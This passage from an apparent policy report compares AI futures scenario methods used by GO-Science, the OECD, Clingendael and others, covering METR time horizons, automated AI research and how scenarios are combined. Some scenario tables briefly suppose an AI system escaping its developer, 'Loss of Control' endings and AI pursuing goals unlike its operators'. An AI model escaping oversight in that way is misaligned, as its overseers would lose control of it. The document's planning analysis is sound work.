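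Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the work left to people limits how much AI can speed up a job. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the job would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. Most of the acceleration that the access argument depends on would therefore come from automating the last few tasks. GO-Science thinks full automation would probably require AI to produce original ideas and do work whose results are hard to check. Without those abilities, human decisions would limit the speed of a highly automated laboratory.

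Outsiders have only partly been able to check Anthropic's position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to private company data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says those models may already have crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning of automated research.

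Planners for 2030 therefore should not treat automated AI research as a remote possibility. A share that rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months could plausibly grow to most of the work within their planning period. But the published evidence can't rule out that this growth will stall on tasks that need original ideas.

### Whether a lead grows and becomes power

Automation has not yet visibly increased the leaders' advantage. While Claude's role at Anthropic was growing quickly, public comparisons still put open-weight models only a few months behind. But these comparisons leave out unreleased models, where a growing lead would appear first.

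*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models when such a lead would last. It tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, AI use, hardware and capital. Some forces widen these gaps and others, such as copying, narrow them. In a much simpler version, suppose a leader is 10 points ahead and copying closes half the gap each year. If feedback from the leader's own AI widens the gap by 30 per cent a year, the gap shrinks by a fifth annually, to about 3 points after five years. If feedback widens it by 70 per cent a year, the gap grows by a fifth annually, to about 25 points after five years.

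Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of assumptions and found both patterns. Automated AI research was enough to produce lasting dominance, but wide use could produce it too. The study also makes access and use harder to separate, because firms that use AI generate experience that improves the models and profits that pay for more chips. A country that neglected adoption could therefore lose its place at the frontier. A follower could delay or prevent dominance based on use if it acted early, but had much less chance against an established lead in automated research.

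The simulations show that both patterns are possible but don't estimate how likely either is. Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that people can deploy it reliably. These assumptions leave out most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so the model can't show whether those obstacles would slow a leader down.

Some analysts leave out use. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) assumes that a nation's total computing capability determines its national power in agentic AI. Two countries with equal computing capability would then be equally powerful, even if one used every chip and the other left half of its capacity idle. This seems hard to defend outside a simplified model.

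The premise that a lead in AI becomes overwhelming military strength has the least evidence, because nobody has had such a lead. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that an AGI might find the way through an enemy's prepared defences with the fewest losses, but the attacker could still lose a great many lives and vehicles. Someone would also have to build and test the weapons the AI designed before generals could use them. Similarly, in Take-Off, the GO-Science scenario with the most capable AI, clinical trials still delay new drugs.

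Those who think access matters more than use have a good reply to part of this argument. Unlike past technologies, a capable AI could help people adopt it by connecting itself to old databases, rewriting procedures and training staff. It could also let new firms replace those that refused to change, as happens in several of GO-Science's scenarios. AI might therefore spread through office work much faster than electricity spread through factories. It would do less to speed up shipbuilding or lawmaking, which matter a good deal in a conflict between states.

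For now, the evidence favours use mattering more than access for most countries, because they can rent or download models close to the best but make little use of them. Access would matter more if automated research widened the leaders' advantage, or if leaders stopped selling their best models. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* asks whether China is trying to build the most advanced AI or is putting its resources elsewhere because it expects to imitate American breakthroughs later. The second strategy would work well if copying stayed easy, but badly if the leader could use its AI to extend its lead.

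### Whether better AI brings wider use

GO-Science generally assumes that higher capability leads to higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. The scores of four of its scenarios reflect this:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 4 |
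| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Adoption depends on more than capability. It is higher in Open Frontier than in Slow Burn because firms can adapt good open-weight models cheaply. High adoption doesn't require wide access either, since adoption is highest in Transformation Economy, where distribution scores lowest but prices are low.

Trends since 2023 give the assumption some support. AI has improved greatly, the share of British businesses that use it has more than doubled, and the average ChatGPT user now interacts with it twice as much. But prices and publicity changed over the same period, so these trends don't show how much of the growth came from better models. GO-Science also cites evidence from Anthropic that people use AI for only a fraction of what it could do.

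Adoption may also come in jumps. Suppose a hospital will let AI sort emergency patients only if it misses fewer than 1 per cent of serious cases. Cutting the miss rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent would change nothing, but cutting it further to 0.9 per cent would let the hospital use AI for every patient. If the law didn't settle who was liable for a missed case, the hospital might refuse even at 0.1 per cent.

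GO-Science acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access were heavily restricted or if organisational, legal and cultural barriers remained, and that public trust could be one of the most important factors. But none of its five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. The two with middling capability have high adoption, and in Take-Off an arms race speeds up adoption. The omission is serious because Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly that combination of high capability and low adoption if AI keeps improving.

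A department could fill the gap with a scenario that combines the capability of Take-Off with the adoption of Slow Burn. Its planners should score attackers separately from public services. A criminal gang has no procurement rules, staff council or liability insurer, and Horowitz's theory implies that small, new groups can change how they work more easily. Hospitals might still be testing an AI security system when gangs were already using equally capable AI to break into hospital networks.

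## The baseline: describing the present and the expected future

A scenario in which AI "slows down" or "spreads widely" needs a point of comparison, which planners call a baseline. They use the word for at least three things: a stocktake, which describes the present; a reference future, which describes what will happen if current trends continue; and a fixed assumption, which planners keep the same in every scenario, whether or not they believe it.

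The gap between open and closed models could appear in a stocktake or a reference future, or as a fixed assumption. Raschka's figure of 93 days in December 2026 belongs in a stocktake. A reference future would extend the trend in the gap to 2030, so its author would have to choose which trend to believe. A planner who wanted to study only the effect of cheaper chips might fix the gap at three months in every scenario. Even if all three planners started with three months, a new measurement of six months would mean correcting the stocktake and perhaps changing the reference future, but the fixed assumption could stay as it was.

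Planners who treat a stocktake as a reference future prepare for a future that looks like the present. If they treat a reference future as a fixed assumption, they don't test how their plan would hold up if the trend broke. Readers who mistake a fixed assumption for a forecast may think the planners expect something they only chose to hold constant.

This confusion is easy because "baseline" has different meanings in these documents. GO-Science hopes its whole set of scenarios will become a "shared baseline" for the British government, but the health department's case study in the same publication uses "baseline" for its assumption that AI will be highly capable. Hobbs and colleagues use the word for a range of four possible paths.

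### Clingendael's stocktake

Clingendael took stock of AI's political, technical and social position before it wrote any scenarios, and condensed what it had learned into ten takeaways, which it did not rank. Six of them bear on who can get advanced AI and how it spreads:

- The United States and China, and to a lesser extent the EU and some of its members, treat AI as a strategic race that requires infrastructure, talent and money.
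- New developers can now reach the top. Elon Musk's company xAI did it with huge investment, while DeepSeek showed that efficient use of resources also counts.
- Open models make powerful AI more widely available, which increases the risk of misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and biotechnology.
- Foreign models may contain hidden vulnerabilities or biases.
- Rules that classify models by the compute used to train them will soon stop working, because equally powerful models will need less of it.
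- AI needs large amounts of electricity, water and rare materials, so countries that expand its use become dependent on whoever supplies them.

The other four concern uncertainty about how mature AI is, the way society uses it, the rise of agents, and progress in types of AI other than language models.

The second point matters a good deal for the Netherlands, but its two examples suggest different policies. A European developer mainly needs money if xAI is the better guide, but very good engineers and the freedom to experiment if DeepSeek is.

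Several of the takeaways are predictions, although they appear in a description of the present. One is the takeaway about compute rules, which the evidence supports. Hobbs and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At that rate of improvement, a developer who needed twice the threshold today could train an equally good model just under it in a little over eight months. A planner should still record this prediction as part of the reference future, because it depends on the trend continuing.

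The stocktake is also dated. Clingendael's list covers concerns about what foreign models might contain, but omits the risk that a foreign government might switch them off. After the American order of June 2026, a Dutch official would have to add that risk.

Clingendael explicitly left human-level general AI out of scope. It describes all recent breakthroughs as "narrow AI", meaning statistical models that predict well in the fields they were trained for, and extrapolates from current trends in such systems. This is an odd description of models that write software, translate and summarise intelligence reports, and GO-Science calls the same models general-purpose. Clingendael itself also concludes that nobody knows how much room for improvement remains, and if that is true, a five-year study can't exclude human-level AI on the evidence.

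A scenario exercise can still exclude general intelligence for convenience. Participants in a one-day workshop could easily spend the morning arguing about how to define it, and Dutch agencies have plenty to prepare for without it. But the exercise then takes its absence as a fixed assumption, and Clingendael's recommendations remain untested against a future that some of the OECD's experts consider plausible by 2030.

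### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs and colleagues describe four paths that AI capability could take. To make each more concrete, they extend the trend in the length of software tasks that the best models complete with a 50% success rate, starting from 137 minutes in 2025.

| Trajectory | Rule for extending the trend | Task length in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours | Speed of airliners after 1960 |
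| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer chips' power |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The days in this table are 24 hours long, since a month in the paper is 43,830 minutes. Twenty-four days are therefore 576 hours, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work. According to the paper's summary, AI in this scenario can do tasks that might take a person a month, so a reader could easily mistake the 24 days for working days and underestimate the extrapolation by a factor of three.

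The main evidence for continued progress is that developers could probably keep increasing training compute at the current rate until 2030, which would allow a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Such a run might draw 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all the data centres in the United States today. Progress could still slow or stall, because larger models may be bringing smaller gains. Developers now also train models to reason by rewarding correct solutions, but this seems to help less outside fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A complete stall would be surprising, however, because researchers have kept finding better algorithms for more than a decade.

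Acceleration depends largely on AI helping to build better AI. The evidence on this was mixed when Hobbs and colleagues wrote. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26 per cent faster. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20 per cent slower with AI, though they believed it had sped them up. The case for acceleration is stronger now, because Anthropic's figures show AI leading a quarter of the research work at one top company by August 2026.

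The OECD team asked nine experts what performance they expected by 2030, what AI would still be unable to do, and what evidence pointed either way. Their expectations matched the middle two of the four trajectories. But all nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, and they had little confidence in their own predictions. Some could imagine AI surpassing people at nearly everything by 2030, and some could imagine a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four trajectories.

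That is a low standard, because a future with a 2 per cent chance would also meet it. The interviews contain more information than the conclusion uses, and a planner with limited time could reasonably spend most of it on the two trajectories the experts expected.

The trajectories can also follow one another. Progress might stay fast until 2027 and then stop. AI in 2030 would then be far better than today's, but followers would have had three years to catch up with the leaders. Two futures with the same capability in 2030 could therefore differ greatly in how many countries have it, so a reference future for access needs to specify more than a level of capability.

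### Whether "progress continues" is neutral

"Progress continues" sounds like a neutral planning assumption. GO-Science uses similar language, grouping its scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. It has no equivalent of the OECD's scenario in which progress stalls, so "continued" is the middle of its three options, and people tend to treat a middle option as the default.

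Continuing the recent trend would require a very large increase in spending. Hobbs and colleagues report that the cost of the compute for training leading models rose 2.8-fold each year from 2015 to 2024. Five more years at that rate would make training about 170 times as expensive. A forecast that progress will continue therefore includes a forecast that investors will pay for this, or that better algorithms will make it unnecessary.

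A planner also has to decide which kind of progress to project. In the OECD's data, the length of tasks that AI could complete doubled every 2.5 months for difficult science questions, every seven months for software and every 20 months for self-driving. A health ministry interested in AI advice would need a different reference future from a defence ministry interested in driverless lorries, even if both chose the same trajectory.

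The baseline also depends on which years the planner uses. Progress in software has been faster since about 2024 than over the whole period since 2019, so a planner could extend either rate and call it the current trend. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

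"Progress continues" is still a useful reference future because planners need an expected path to recognize surprises. They should record which measure they extended, from which years, and how much spending must grow for the trend to continue. Otherwise, two departments could both choose "continues" without noticing that they expect different things.

### What the British exercises hold fixed

GO-Science's scenarios leave out new British policy, so it warns that AI could cause serious harm "without government intervention". Someone who read the scenarios as forecasts would miss that condition and expect more harm than GO-Science does.

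The assumption is difficult to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on shared safety standards. Britain would presumably be one of them, and signing up would be a new policy. The baseline also goes out of date as new policies are adopted. Suppose a scenario written in 2026 has 100 serious AI failures a year in British hospitals, and a proposed inspection scheme would prevent half of them. If Parliament passes a separate law in 2027 that cuts the number to 70, the scheme would prevent only 35. A department still using the 2026 baseline would overstate the scheme's benefit by more than 40 per cent.

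To keep AI capability high, the health department dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows and extended the other three (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) further into the future. Capability still varies widely among these three. AI roughly matches an average person at most mental work in the first two and outperforms experts at nearly all of it in Take-Off.

This suited the department's purpose, but there is a risk that someone will later call a plan robust because it worked in all three scenarios. For example, a plan to stop training medical secretaries because AI will replace them might do well in all three but fail in Slow Burn, where AI still needs regular human help. The department would have to bring back at least one of the slow scenarios before committing money it couldn't recover.

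### Scores that start from the present

GO-Science scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, but the ends of the scale are only the most extreme outcomes it considers plausible for 2030. A score of 1 for adoption still means people and businesses use AI regularly, though mostly for certain tasks and with tight limits on what it may do alone. A 5 for security still includes some malicious use, because nobody could prevent all of it.

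The scale starts from present AI use to make the differences between scenarios easier to see. Many people already use AI, so if the scale started at no use, every plausible future would be near the top and the scenarios would look almost alike.

The drawback is that scores from different years can't be compared directly. Suppose planners in 2023 set 1 at 20 per cent of firms using AI and 5 at 80 per cent, then in 2026 moved these to 40 and 90 per cent. A future in which half of firms use AI would score 3 on the first scale and 1.8 on the second. Someone comparing the two charts would think the planners now expected less use of AI, when only the scale had changed.

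The OECD avoids this by measuring AI against people. It scores nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects, and 5 always means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. In the "progress accelerates" scenario, AI reaches 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two involving robots. These scores will mean the same in 2030 as they do now, but the scale stops at 5. The OECD has to write "more than 5" for any AI that surpasses people, which doesn't distinguish a system slightly better than an expert from one far better.

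### METR's moving measurements

The figures for software tasks in both exercises come from METR and use its 50 per cent time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced. They timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, and the model may take far less.

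In simplified form, the chance *p* that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

*H* is the model's time horizon, and *b* measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Hobbs and colleagues report that GPT-5 could do 26-minute tasks with 80 per cent success. With an *H* of 137 minutes, this makes *b* about 0.83. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed at about 26 per cent of tasks that take a person eight hours. It would therefore be unsafe to hand over tasks as long as the horizon, and an office that needed 80 per cent success would have to keep to tasks about a fifth as long.

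METR has had to replace its tasks as models improved. METR (2026) noted in February that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. That month it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the figure GO-Science quotes. Very few tasks were long enough to test such a model properly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 per cent range for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours.

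In November METR published results from a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the original ones and others that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

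Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, but in a January revision, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about 6.4 months. The long-run figure is probably higher because it includes models as old as GPT-2, when progress was slower.

A horizon measured on the new tasks can't safely be compared with one measured on the old ones, because the difference may come from the tasks rather than the models. Forecasts based on such measurements can also become outdated within weeks. In January, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra expected about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March, after that model's successor was estimated at 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too low.

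The choice of growth rate quickly changes the reference future. After one year, a 12-hour horizon would become about 39 hours (about a week of full-time work) if it doubled every seven months, and 96 hours (nearly two and a half weeks) if it doubled every four months.

An outdated starting point can invalidate one scenario and make others indistinguishable. The OECD used information up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. The time horizon METR estimated that month was already well above the four hours at which "progress stalls" was supposed to level off, as was the bottom of its 95 per cent range. If "progress continues" started from 12 hours instead and kept its seven-month doubling, it would pass one month in the summer of 2029. Hobbs and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond a month, because they think the measure stops being useful at that point. The table's 2030 entry for both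 "continues" and "accelerates" would then be "more than a month".

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This is fairly good news for planners, because if horizons double every four months, an error of that size moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

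It is much less certain how far any of this applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The true gap could be considerably smaller, because Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on another index and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But models were also weaker at untidy work in other tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none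 of the tests useful.

METR's trend is therefore a more reliable guide for a ministry that wants to know whether AI could find flaws in its software than for one that wants AI to draft its foreign policy. For the second ministry, a reference future based on software tasks would probably assume AI progress that is too fast.

GO-Science tried to keep its scenarios from going out of date by describing what AI can do in 2030 rather than following individual models. This helps, but some of the descriptions are already close to the present. In its slowest trajectory, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Four months before publication, METR estimated that the best model could already complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, or one and a half working days, though with only 50 per cent success. Planners could keep the stocktake as a separate, dated document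 and revise it every few months. They would then need to rewrite the scenarios only when the present moved outside the range they were meant to cover.

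## How uncertainties are combined into a few scenarios

A ministry can't test its plans against every combination of outcomes, because the number of combinations grows too quickly as uncertainties are added. Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations. In 2023 GO-Science started with 27 smaller uncertainties, which at two outcomes each would have given more than 134 million. Teams therefore discard almost all the possible futures, and their choice of which to keep affects which policies look good later.

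### Two axes and four quadrants

Clingendael used the two-axis matrix that Schwartz popularised. It crossed access to AI with how disruptively AI develops to get four quadrants:

| | Limited Dutch and European access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Less disruptive development | Quadrant 1: closed American and Chinese models dominate, and open-source AI has developed little. The Netherlands falls behind while others prosper. | Quadrant 2: open-source models dominate. States and private groups can all build their own applications. |
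| Very disruptive development | Quadrant 4: only the US and China have highly advanced AI. Open-source models are easy to get but much weaker. | Quadrant 3: open and closed models both advance quickly. Europe, the Gulf, Brazil and Japan have competitive closed models of their own. |

A matrix lets readers change one uncertainty at a time. Access widens from quadrant 1 to quadrant 2 while development stays fairly slow, and development speeds up from quadrant 1 to quadrant 4 while access stays limited. An official can therefore see whether a plan fails because of poor access or because of disruptive AI.

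The third dimension, the availability of open-source models, could have doubled the four quadrants to eight, but Clingendael gave each quadrant only one level of availability. Open models are strong in quadrants 2 and 3 and weak in quadrants 1 and 4, so this dimension mostly repeats the access axis. No quadrant covers a future in which the Netherlands gets excellent closed models through an agreement with Washington while open models remain poor. Dutch officials would then have good tools and criminals mostly wouldn't, which is a very different security problem from the one in quadrant 2.

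Clingendael developed only the three quadrants that differed most from the present, and dropped quadrant 1 because it was closest to the status quo. This is reasonable, since officials already plan for a world like today's. But open models are weakest in quadrant 1, which makes it the hardest test of one obvious Dutch plan, which is for a ministry to run an open model on its own machines in case it loses its American supplier.

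The quadrant's resemblance to the present is also debatable. Dutch users could rent leading American models in 2025, so "limited access" described their position only if access meant the ability to build or control such models. In June 2026, GO-Science reported that open-weight models were matching closed ones after about three months, which is hard to reconcile with open-source AI that has "developed to a limited extent". A team may therefore drop a quadrant as too familiar even though it differs from the present in important ways.

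### Five axes and 32 combinations

With more than two axes, a team can no longer draw every combination on one page. GO-Science used morphological analysis in 2023 to deal with this, which means listing all the combinations and removing those that contradict themselves. Each of its five axes ran between two extremes. Capability, for instance, ranged from gradual improvement under human supervision to an early form of AGI that sets its own goals. Access ranged from centralised systems owned mainly by large technology companies to open-source models that many people run locally.

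Five axes with two possible outcomes each give 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, combinations. Judging pairs of outcomes is easier than judging 32 complete futures. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair of axes has four pairs of outcomes, so there are 40 to check. Suppose the team decides that people would never use AI widely if it were unsafe. The other three axes can still take any value, so this decision removes 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8, combinations. A second decision removes between 4 and 8 more, depending on how many of its combinations the first already removed.

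These checks left 13 combinations. As few as four exclusions can produce that number. For example, 13 remain if the five axes are arranged in a row and no two neighbours can both be at their high end. A shortlist like this can therefore depend on a few judgements, and a team that publishes them lets outsiders see which one ruled out the future they care about.

Experts then voted for the final five scenarios, looking for a diverse and interesting set. Voting for scenarios individually is an awkward way to get diversity, because diversity is a property of the whole set. If seven of ten voters worry most about open-source misuse, three similar scenarios about it could all be chosen. Voting on complete sets would be safer, as would picking one scenario at a time and requiring each new one to differ from those already chosen.

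Including all 40 pairs of outcomes takes at least six scenarios, so even the most diverse set of five leaves some pairs out. A team that uses five ought to know which pairs are missing.

GO-Science called its two-ended axes unrealistic and used them only to narrow down the possible scenarios. Once it had five scenarios, it added detail and scored each one from 1 to 5, including intermediate scores.

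### Thirty combinations and a preference for extremes

Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three arrangements of leading developers (many, a few or one). That makes 5 × 2 × 3, or 30, combinations, from which they chose five. Their stated reasons do much of the narrowing:

- They treated a plateau and continued fast progress as interchangeable, because people living through a plateau couldn't be sure that a breakthrough wouldn't end it. This leaves 24 combinations.
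- They skipped AI at roughly human level, which they expect to lead almost immediately to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. This leaves 18.
- For the slower rates of progress, they kept only AI that people can control. Less capable systems are easier to control, and controllable systems spread further and so create more risk of misuse. This leaves 12.

They kept controllable superintelligence even though they think it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. More generally, they favoured extreme futures because they considered them more challenging and more neglected. This seems reasonable for a one-day workshop with security officials, whose departments already spend most of their time on milder problems.

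Two of the chosen scenarios are almost identical, except that a single actor controls superintelligence in one and at least two actors do in the other. Comparing them therefore shows mainly how the number of actors affects the consequences.

In both slower futures, however, many companies in many countries develop AI, and none of the stated reasons explains why. The set therefore has no future in which one or two companies dominate AI that is well short of superintelligence. An official who used only this set would tend to associate concentrated control with superintelligence and could overlook a monopoly on less advanced AI.

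### Nine factors and ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations. It checked for conflicts among triplets of outcomes as well as pairs, because three outcomes can conflict even if any two of them are compatible. One combination that only the triplet check ruled out was a clear front-runner, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement.

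However, the rule may exclude too much. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of all its competitors, the American lead would be negative, and therefore less than a year, so all three conditions would be true together. Taken literally, the rule excludes scenarios in which a Chinese company leads, which many security officials would want to examine.

The Centre for Future Generations used three more rules to narrow its set of scenarios. It left out scenarios where the US and China are in an arms race but AI hasn't automated AI research. In scenarios without that automation, it also didn't treat the unsolved problem of alignment (getting AI to pursue its developers' goals) as a separate concern. It also left out scenarios where powerful open-weight models exist but aren't misused on a large scale.

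The four rules leave 210 of the 512 possible combinations. The factors for automated research, alignment and rivalry can still combine in 5 of 8 ways, those for a front-runner, the American lead and a treaty in 7 of 8, and those for open weights and misuse in 3 of 4. The ninth factor can take either value, which gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. The team then used its own judgement to group similar futures into about ten storylines.

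Outside experts changed these storylines further. The team first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, until some of the experts argued that rival powers might settle into a long standoff. It kept both possibilities as separate endings. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, present the finished set of five scenarios and ten endings:

| Scenario | How it develops | Endings |
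|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Progress slows and smaller, cheaper models spread | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | A few American companies take control of the market | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | An AI system escapes its developer and governments start to cooperate | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | The US and China run secret state-backed projects | Hot War; Multipolar World |
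| Take-off | AI automates its own development | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

Özcan and colleagues also place the scenarios on a chart with two main variables, the speed of progress and how concentrated the development of the best systems is. The chart resembles the matrix that Clingendael used to generate its futures, but it is meant to help readers compare the scenarios, so it doesn't need one in every corner. Özcan and colleagues say the positions are only approximate.

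Paired endings also show which events matter. In The Plateau, the fictional company FrontierAI makes one last enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors lose interest and AI becomes cheap, modest and widely available. If it succeeds, a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model four months later, and hackers soon use versions without safeguards. An official who found this plausible could watch for the results of unusually large training runs. But ten endings that share five beginnings cover less variety than ten separate scenarios would.

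### Six scales and 15,625 combinations

For its 2026 edition, GO-Science rewrote its earlier scenarios and adjusted many of their scores. Four of the five 2026 scenarios have a clear predecessor from 2023, and the fifth, Augmented Growth, is new. There are now six scales, each from 1 to 5, so 15,625 (5<sup>6</sup>) combinations are possible.

On the scale for "distribution and model access", 1 stands for a frontier monopolised by a few, with open models far behind, and 5 for many competitors, equally good open models and prices that everybody can afford. The full scores are:

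| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are less exact than they look. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself lists a 3. The difference hardly changes the story, but a department that used the scores in a budget formula would get a different result depending on which one it chose.

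Across the five scenarios in the newer set, access tends to fall as capability rises. The correlation between the two scores is −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In the 2023 set it was slightly positive, at 0.22. Five invented scenarios can't show how capability affects access in the real world, but readers who learn about AI from the newer set will more easily assume that only a few actors will have very capable AI.

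### Very capable AI in many hands

None of the 2026 scenarios combines the highest capability score with an access score of 4 or 5. GO-Science's 2023 set included such a scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which developers release highly capable open-source models. It scores 5 for both capability and access.

GO-Science merged that scenario with another, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, to make Take-Off. It explained that the two overlapped because both involved AI whose goals might differ from its operators'. But they were opposites on access, scoring 5 and 1. Take-Off keeps the shared feature but scores 2 on access, so the merger lost the main difference between them.

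Clingendael's quadrant 3 combines disruptive progress with wide access, but it isn't an exact counterpart because the study excludes general AI. Its disruptive systems probably belong nearer the middle of GO-Science's capability scale. GO-Science's scenarios also lack a combination of mid-scale capability and wide access, since the two with a capability score of 3 have access scores of 3 and 1.

The Take-off scenario of Özcan and colleagues is a closer match. In it, FrontierAI offers customers a superintelligent system through an API. Two months later, a fictional Chinese company, UnboundAI, launches its own in three sizes and publishes the weights of the two smaller ones. UnboundAI knows the risks but is more afraid that American companies will dominate the world market.

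GO-Science expects the opposite, because rapid progress would favour the largest companies and because leading developers would stop publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues accept something similar in their Arms Race scenario, where China merges its AI companies into a consortium that no longer publishes weights.

Much therefore depends on what the second-placed country does. It has good reason to keep its models secret if it hopes to win the race, but may prefer to give them away if it expects to lose, so that the leader can't charge the whole world for access. A government could switch between the two as its prospects changed.

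Leaving out very capable, widely available AI is harder to justify in scenarios meant for testing policies than in a forecast, where it could be defended as unlikely. GO-Science doesn't claim to have chosen the most likely futures, and this is one of the combinations that would strain a country's defences most. A department could fill the gap by rewriting Take-Off with an access score of 4 and a trailing developer that publishes its model's weights. A score of 5 would be less convincing, since many people who downloaded the model would lack the chips to run it well.

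### When one axis moves another

GO-Science lists in an annex how its axes affect one another. It expects higher capability to go with narrower access, weaker security and less international cooperation. It also expects wider access to go with weaker security and less cooperation.

Some of these links are weaker than they appear in the list. Outsiders can easily remove an open model's safeguards, but they can also test and study it more thoroughly than a closed one, which helps security. Rapid progress could set off an arms race or frighten governments into working together.

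The link between wide access and low cooperation has the least support. In the annex, GO-Science explains only that cheaper training would help open-source developers compete, which is a reason to expect wider access but not worse relations between states. Elsewhere it gives a better reason, which is that open models make shared rules harder to enforce. But its own scenarios don't follow the pattern, since Transformation Economy and Take-Off have both the narrowest access and the lowest scores for cooperation.

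Links can also work against each other. More capable AI directly worsens security, but it also narrows access, which should improve security. Working out the net effect requires estimating the size of both effects.

A two-axis matrix hides these problems because it gives all four corners equal space. If disruptive progress narrows access, quadrants 2 and 4 of the Dutch matrix are the outcomes to expect, and quadrants 1 and 3 each need an extra cause. Yet Clingendael thought quadrant 1 most resembled the world of 2025. Either the link between progress and access is fairly weak, or something outside the matrix was already limiting Dutch access.

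Linked axes also mislead readers who imagine changing one while the other stays fixed. An official might compare quadrants 4 and 3 and conclude that wider access would be good for the Netherlands. But promoting open models to widen access would also change who could attack Dutch networks, so the official would have to compare two worlds that differ in several ways.

### Adding up the influences

A stricter method, cross-impact balance analysis, includes the links in the calculation. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, explain it with the example of Germany's energy transition, but it works for any set of factors. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3. The total for state *l* of factor *j* is:

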